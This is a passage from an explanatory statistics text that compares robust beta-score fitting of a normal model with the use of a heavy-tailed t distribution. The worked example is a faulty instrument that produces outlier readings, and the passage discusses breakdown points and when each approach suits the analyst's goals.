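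An analyst can also show how the estimate changes with a. An estimate that changes sharply near a = 0 and then levels off suggests a few distant outliers. For the faulty instrument, the centre falls from 1 to almost 0 by a = 0.1 and stays there. In the mixture example, Jewson and colleagues found that the normal and t models gave almost identical predictions at every power they tried from 0.2 upwards.

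If the estimate keeps drifting, as it did for the normal curve fitted to exponential waiting times, the model probably has the wrong shape. No power is correct in that case, and a different model would help more than a more careful choice of a.

### Using a heavy-tailed model instead

The main alternative is to keep the log score and replace the normal model with a heavier-tailed one. Fitting a t distribution with five degrees of freedom to the faulty instrument's readings, with both centre and scale estimated, gives a centre of 0.02, compared with 1 for the normal model under the log score. The scale is 24% larger than it would be without the faults. A normal model fitted with the beta score at a = 0.5 has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation only 2% too large.

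The t model is less robust in its scale because it reduces the effect of an outlier without removing it. At the fitted scale, the average of 6z²/(5 + z²) over the data must equal 1, where z is the distance from the centre divided by the scale. This term is almost 6 for a very distant outlier, so if more than a sixth of the data are outliers, the fitted scale grows without limit as they move away. Jewson cites Gagnon and Hayashi, who found cases in regression where the tails of the t distribution were not heavy enough for the fit to ignore outliers. Such cases motivated a model with heavier tails, the log-Pareto-tailed normal.

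A heavy-tailed model is preferable when extreme values are part of what the analyst wants to predict, as with daily losses at a bank. It also gives an ordinary posterior, so she doesn't need to calibrate a learning rate if the model is adequate. She can also use the data to estimate how heavy the tails are.

The beta score is preferable when the extreme values are errors and the analyst wants to describe the rest of the data with a model whose parameters she understands. It also applies directly to labels and test answers, where the model often has no obvious heavy-tailed version.

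Neither method predicts the faults well. One reading in twenty is near 20, but the fitted t distribution gives readings above 15 a probability of about one in 60,000, and the beta-score normal gives them practically none. An analyst who also needs to predict the faults should model them as a separate group with its own share of the data.
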